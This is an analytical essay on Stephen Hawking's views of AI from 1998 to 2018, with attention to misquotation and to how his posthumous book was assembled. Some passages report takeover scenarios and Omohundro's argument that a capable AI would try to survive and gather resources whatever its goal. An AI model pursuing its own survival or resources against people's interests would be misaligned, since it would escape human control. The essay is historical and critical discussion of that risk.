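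The most common reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and the understanding could belong to the whole. Penrose, who had some sympathy with this reply, found the Chinese room persuasive for simple programs but saw no logical reason why a person carrying out a very complicated program should notice the program's awareness. The comparison with digestion is also open to question, because intelligence may be more like arithmetic, and a simulated calculator produces real sums even though a simulated stomach produces no nutrients.

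Hawking said only that circuits could make computers "act in an intelligent way", and he dismissed the question of true intelligence with the words "whatever that may be". Some supporters of AI went much further. According to a review in The New York Review of Books of Penrose's first book on the subject, their view implied that computers as complex as the human brain will be conscious. Hawking's claim is compatible with Searle's position, since Searle's Chinese room also acts intelligently.

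Hawking's view conflicts with Penrose's, because Penrose thought that computers would fall short in their outward behaviour as well. In 1990 he guessed that no ordinary computer would properly pass the Turing test, at least in the foreseeable future. In the test, a judge questions a hidden person and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran it with five-minute conversations, and judges picked the language model GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. Penrose had wanted much longer questioning, but the result still makes his prediction look a good deal weaker.

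### Machines that design machines

The idea that intelligent computers would design better ones was more than thirty years old when Hawking used it. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Alan Turing, set it out in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could do the same. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The process of machines designing better machines is now usually called recursive self-improvement.

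Hawking's argument is weaker than Good's because it assumes less about the machines. Good's machine is by definition better than the best human designers, so it can design a better machine. Hawking's machines only have to be intelligent. He was right to say only that they could "presumably" design better computers, since most intelligent people could not design a computer, and it takes thousands of specialists to produce a new chip. He also did not say how fast the improvement would be, or whether each generation would be harder to design than the last.

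AI now helps to build AI. In May 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and tests programs, had found a faster way to do one of the calculations used in training Google's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve ran on Gemini, so Gemini had slightly sped up the training of its successors. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in one of Google's forthcoming AI chips, which is closer to what Hawking had in mind. In February 2026 OpenAI said that its engineers had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, to find faults in the model's own training, manage its release and interpret its test results.

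These examples fit Hawking's prediction, but they do not yet amount to the explosion Good described. People still chose the goals and decided which results to use, and a 1% saving compounds into a large gain only if many others follow. The machines have also mostly improved software, which can change in days, whereas a new generation of chips takes years to design and manufacture.

### The missing rungs

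Hawking pictured a ladder of complexity with the earthworm near the bottom and the human at the top. AI did not develop in that order. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. By late 2026 AI systems were proving major theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove. These proofs count against Penrose's view that finding them takes an understanding no computer can have. They do not refute his argument from Gödel's theorem, because that theorem does not rule out any proof a computer actually derives from axioms.

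Simulating a worm has gone much more slowly. A team in Cambridge published the wiring diagram of *C. elegans* in 1986, and a volunteer project called OpenWorm has been trying to build a digital copy of the animal since 2011. In December 2024 researchers in Beijing published one of the most detailed models so far, which joins 136 of the worm's 302 neurons to a simulated body. It reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl towards food but is still far from a faithful copy of the whole nervous system. The main obstacle is a lack of data, so the delay doesn't suggest that worms do something computers cannot. A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly or how the connections change as the worm learns.

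AI developers got round the problem by training large networks of very simplified neurons on text and other data, rather than copying brains. The training finds an organisation that works, a step Hawking's argument from complexity had left out. GPT-3, which could already write passable essays in 2020, had 175 billion adjustable connections, less than a five-hundredth of the number in a human brain. Hawking was right that circuits could act intelligently, but he seems to have been wrong that they would first have to become as complicated as people.

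## From the 1998 lecture to the warnings of 2014 to 2018

Hawking described humans and machines as competitors only once in the White House lecture, when he said that humans had to grow more complex "if biological systems are to keep ahead of electronic ones". Three and a half years later, he told a German magazine that computers might take over.

### The Focus interview

Focus magazine ran an interview with Hawking in September 2001, along with an introduction to his forthcoming book *The Universe in a Nutshell*, IT World Canada reported. The interviewer asked which was more likely to follow mankind, robots with superior artificial intelligence or a genetically engineered "super race".

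British newspapers reported the story a day before the magazine appeared, and they led with genetics. In *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking*, Paton Walsh (2001) reported in The Observer that Hawking recommended genetic modification to keep ahead of computers. Carrell (2001), in *Hawking* for the Independent on Sunday, also put genetic engineering first and gave wiring computers to the brain as the alternative. Rees wrote in the New Zealand Herald that people must change their DNA "or be left behind".

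The website of Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who writes about the future of AI, reported the story and asked Hawking for his original words. Angelica (2001) published them in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*. Hawking had said that genetic engineering would improve the human race, but slowly, because it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a change to the genetic code, whereas computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He saw "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over". He therefore thought people urgently needed direct connections between brains and computers, so that computers would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it.

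Angelica blamed the error on translation from English into German and back. That explains the odd wording better than it explains the emphasis. Carrell and Rees both mentioned the brain connections, and Rees quoted Hawking as wanting them "as quickly as possible". IT World Canada mentioned the 18-year delay, but Carrell and Rees did not. Without the delay, genetic engineering looks like Hawking's main defence against computers, even though he had just explained why it would be slow.

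The newspapers also quoted Hawking as saying that people should follow the genetic road "if we want biological systems to remain superior to electronic ones". This sentence is not in the answer that Angelica published, but it closely resembles his White House remark. *The Universe in a Nutshell* repeats that part of the lecture, so Focus may have taken the sentence from the book. The journalists probably did not invent it. They combined an old reason for redesigning people with a new warning about computers.

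### Eighteen years against eighteen months

On Hawking's figures, a scientist who altered an embryo in 2001 would see the adult result 18 years later, in 2019. Computer speed, doubling every 18 months, would by then have doubled 12 times, making computers about 4,000 times as fast. With a doubling every two years, the factor falls to 512. With a doubling every 21 or 22 months, the rate at which transistor counts grew between the Pentium II and the H100, it is about a thousand. Over the same 18 years, natural evolution, at Hawking's rate of one bit a year, would have added 18 bits to human DNA.

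Hawking's comparison is inexact because it sets the time a child takes to grow up against the rate at which computers get faster. A computer that is 4,096 times as fast is not 4,096 times as intelligent, and some genetic changes show their effects long before adulthood. His point is stronger as one about trial and error. A computer designer can test a machine and build a better one that fixes its mistakes within a couple of years, while someone trying to raise adult intelligence through DNA has to wait most of a generation to learn whether the first attempt worked.

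This reasoning also undermines what Hawking said in 1998. If computers improve that much faster, redesigning human DNA cannot keep biological systems ahead of them for long. He needed a quicker remedy, so he proposed the brain connections.

Kurzweil (2001) had not seen the original wording when he called the genetic plan "absurdly slow" in *Response to Stephen Hawking*. He argued that machines would pass human intelligence before the first engineered generation grew up. Hawking had made much the same point in the part that most reports left out. Kurzweil added that gene therapy for adults would avoid the wait but would not help, because a brain built from DNA's instructions would still be made of cells, and electronic circuits were already 100 million times faster than the connections between neurons.

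Kurzweil agreed with Hawking about connecting brains to computers, and suggested doing it with microscopic robots that would communicate with neurons by radio. But he expected this to keep people level with AI only until about the middle of the century. The electronic part of a combined mind would keep improving while the biological part stayed the same. If the two started equal and the electronic part doubled every 18 months, the brain would supply only one part in 4,097 of the total after 18 years, and it is unclear in what sense the person would have kept up.

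Kurzweil was not troubled by this. He regarded intelligent machines as the next step of a civilisation that people had built, and disagreed with Hawking's view that AI was "a fate to be avoided". When he read the corrected version, he said it was closer to his own thinking.

### The statements of December 2014

Hawking's best-known warning came thirteen years later, in answer to a question about his own equipment. He was in London on 2 December 2014 to show a new communication system from Intel, which used a simple form of AI to predict his words. He said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*. AFP (2014) has a fuller quotation that begins with "I think", which the BBC left out.

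On the same occasion he repeated the newspaper version of the Focus answer, this time correctly. The Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* gives the 18 years, the 18 months and the takeover in the same order as in 2001. Other phrases come from the 1996 lecture *Life in the Universe*, where Hawking used them about people who redesign their own DNA and people who do not.

| Earlier wording | Wording in December 2014 |
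|---|---|
| Computers "double their speed and memories every 18 months" (2001, Angelica) | Computers "double their speed and memory capacity every 18 months" (Financial Times) |
| "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take over" (2001, Angelica) | "The risk is that computers develop intelligence and take over" (Financial Times) |
| Redesigned humans "improving themselves at an ever-increasing rate" (1996, Hawking) | AI would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate" (BBC) |
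| Unimproved humans "won't be able to compete" (1996, Hawking) | Humans "couldn't compete, and would be superseded" (BBC) |

In 1996 Hawking expected the winners of the competition to be descended from humans, so the human race would go on in an altered form. In 2014 he made AI the winner and all humans the losers. He had also dropped the remedy of brain connections, which he called for in the Focus answer immediately after describing the takeover. In the Financial Times, the takeover leads instead to humans being superseded. Hawking did call for space colonies as protection against a disaster on Earth, but it is not obvious how a colony would protect anyone from machines that could also travel there. In 1996 he had thought that machines would find the journey easier than humans would.

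On the day Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race, he also listed the threats to human survival for the Financial Times. He named nuclear war, global warming and genetically engineered viruses, but not AI. The list closely matches one in the 1996 lecture. He was apparently adding warnings about AI to things he already said without revising the rest.

### What was new

Hawking had already raised the possibility in 1996, without alarm, that machines would replace people as the next stage of life. From 2014 he presented human extinction as a danger that people should work to prevent, and he began to suggest ways to do so.

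In May 2014 The Independent published an article by Hawking, the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They argued that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. Hardly anyone was doing serious research on those risks outside a few small non-profit institutes. The four compared this to a superior alien civilisation announcing that it would arrive in a few decades and humanity replying that it would leave the lights on. In January 2015 Hawking signed an open letter calling for research on how to keep AI beneficial. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark had helped to found and Hawking advised.

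The most important new argument, which concerned an AI's goals, appeared in a Reddit question session. Hawking took questions in July 2015 and posted his answers in October, according to FLOOD Magazine's *Months in the making, Stephen Hawking’s AMA is Unveiled on Reddit* (2015). He wrote that the real risk was competence rather than malice. Someone building a hydroelectric dam may flood an anthill without hating ants, and a very capable AI could similarly harm people if its goals left out something they needed. Crediting the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, Hawking added that such a system would probably try to survive and gather resources whatever its goal was, because both would help it to succeed.

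In 2001 Hawking had hoped to prevent a takeover by joining computers to people. According to the argument about goals, the danger lies in the machine's goals, and making the machine faster or cleverer only makes a badly chosen goal more harmful. Researchers would instead have to work out how to give machines suitable goals. Hawking thought they should start well before anyone switched on such a machine, because the work might take decades.

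At a conference in London in May 2015, Hawking said that computers would overtake humans within the next hundred years. He was more careful on Reddit, where he said that AI researchers had no consensus about the timing and told readers not to trust anyone who claimed to know whether it would happen in their lifetimes.

Hawking still talked about AI's benefits when he opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute in Cambridge, in October 2016. In his speech (Hawking, 2016, *LCFI Launch*), he hoped that AI would help to end disease and poverty and undo some of the damage from industrialisation. He also warned of autonomous weapons and "new ways for the few to oppress the many", and said that AI might develop a will of its own that conflicted with people's. Fear of a conflicting will is more familiar than the fear about the anthill, which requires no hostility.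 He concluded that nobody yet knew whether powerful AI would be the best or worst thing ever to happen to people.

### Two forecasts in one book

*Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, published in October 2018, seven months after Hawking's death, contains two different assessments of computers. Chapter 7, on whether people will survive on Earth, reprints most of the White House lecture. In it, Hawking still says that computers "show no sign of intelligence" and are simpler than an earthworm's brain, and that not much of the growth in complexity will happen in the next hundred years. Two chapters later, in *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?*, he says that computers are likely to overtake humans within that time if Moore's law continues. He also mentions self-driving cars and a computer's victory at the board game Go in that chapter.

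The two forecasts contradict each other when they appear in one book with a single date. They would be just about compatible if each kept its original date, because a century from 1998 ends in 2098 and a century from 2018 ends in 2118, which leaves twenty years for computers to overtake people.

The reason is how the book was put together. Hawking began it in 2017 and did not finish it, according to the Gulf Times' *Hawking's final book offers brief answers to big questions*. The Independent had reported earlier in 2018 that the project was only under discussion when he died, and that his estate then decided to go ahead. Either way, his family and colleagues completed it from his archive of speeches, interviews and essays. His daughter Lucy said they wanted the "most definitive, clearest, most authentic answers that he gave", which need not be his latest ones. Physics World's reviewer, in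 *Stephen Hawking's final book*, found the editing seamless and kept wondering whether each sentence was old or new.

Chapter 7 is therefore weak evidence that Hawking still expected little from computers in 2018. It shows that he thought so in 1998 and that nobody removed the passage. Someone revised it to add that Moore's law has begun to slow, but it is unclear whether that was Hawking.

Chapter 9 has a similar problem. Much of it repeats the article that Hawking wrote with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, the answers from Reddit and parts of the 2016 speech. One passage seems to come from the BBC's news story, in which the reporter wrote that Hawking "fears the consequences of creating something that can match or surpass humans". In the book this becomes "I fear the consequences", followed by the same words. The BBC then quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of a chatbot, who believed that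 people would stay in charge of the technology "for a decently long time". The book attributes a garbled version of this to unnamed "others", with "decently long time" intact. Whoever compiled the chapter apparently presented the reporter's summary as Hawking's own words.

Still, chapter 9 of *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* is the better guide to Hawking's late views, because its main claims match statements he made between 2014 and 2016. Readers can now buy the chapter without the passage that contradicts it in *Will Artificial Intelligence Outsmart Us?* (Hachette, 2022), a short paperback that pairs it with the chapter on alien life. A new edition of *Brief Answers* went on sale in August 2026, and Hachette's page for the book still advertises "his final thoughts".

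### How Hawking reused his words

Hawking had worked from stored text for decades. His software let him save up to half an hour of speech in a file and play it back to an audience, according to *Collaboration and mediation* (Dean and Gordon, 2024), an account of his archive by two of its archivists. He often gave the same lecture more than once, sometimes under a new title. The Tata Institute of Fundamental Research's abstract for *Science in the Future*, a public lecture in Mumbai, starts with *Star Trek* and moves on to world population and particle physics, much as the White House lecture does.

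Hawking also reused answers in interviews. The anthropologist Hélène Mialet, who studied him and the people around him for *Hawking Incorporated* (2012), found that his assistants kept an archive from which he could call up earlier comments. In a review, *In search of the real Stephen Hawking*, Harris (2013) noted that journalists then treated each answer as a new revelation. Hawking dismissed comparisons with Newton and Einstein as "media hype" at the White House, and gave Highfield (2001) the same answer for the Daily Telegraph. In 1996 he compared meeting aliens to Columbus's arrival in America. He repeated the comparison in 2015 in what El País presented as an exclusive interview, and Maxim made fun of this in *That Exclusive New Stephen Hawking Interview Isn’t That New or Exclusive*.

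Hawking's collaborator Andrew Strominger recalled that people used to measure Hawking's speech in words per minute and later in minutes per word, as Charles Seife recounts in his critical biography *Hawking Hawking* (2021). Ings, reviewing the book for The Spectator, concluded that Hawking had become a "computerised patchwork" of stored responses. The mathematician Peter Woit, in a review also titled *Hawking Hawking*, wrote that most of the later popular books were no good and that Hawking had not written them.

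Ings goes too far, because a person who chooses an old answer may still mean it. But a repeated sentence is better evidence of what Hawking thought when he composed it than when he played it back. His changes are more revealing, because he wrote so slowly that replacing a phrase took real effort. In 2014 he replaced the redesigned humans with AI.

### A sharper view or a change of mind

Hawking was worried about AI well before 2014. In autumn 2001 he told Focus that computers might take over, in nearly the same sentence he used in 2014. *The Universe in a Nutshell*, with its calm passage from the White House lecture, appeared that same autumn, so his milder texts do not show that he was unworried when they came out. It is unclear whether he already had this fear in March 1998, since the lecture shows no sign of it beyond the wish to keep ahead.

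The main evidence that Hawking really changed his mind is the timing he predicted. In 1998 he expected little to happen for a century, but by 2015 he expected computers to overtake people within a century. His opinion of Moore's law had not changed, and his 1998 figures already implied that computers would match the human brain by about the middle of the twenty-first century, so the 2015 prediction fits his premises better. Progress in AI or his association with Russell and Tegmark may have persuaded him, or he may simply have taken his own arithmetic further. *Posthumously publishing Hawking* (Demming, 2018) reports that his former student Fay Dowker said at the launch of his last book that rigorous calculation could change his mind. She was talking about physics, where he openly admitted errors, but he seems never to have said that he had been wrong about computers.

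At the Cambridge centre in 2016, Hawking said that he and a few others had called for more research in 2014. That year is a good date for the start of his campaign, though his concern began earlier. He also made the argument about goals during these years, taking much of it from people who worked on AI.

Hawking's view that machines could be a form of life changed much less. In the 1996 lecture he argued that computer viruses should count as life, and he described self-designing machines as a new form of it. He returned to the idea in a Wired interview in November 2017, four months before he died, this time introducing it with the words "I fear". He said that if people design computer viruses, someone will design AI that improves and replicates itself, and that this would be a new form of life.
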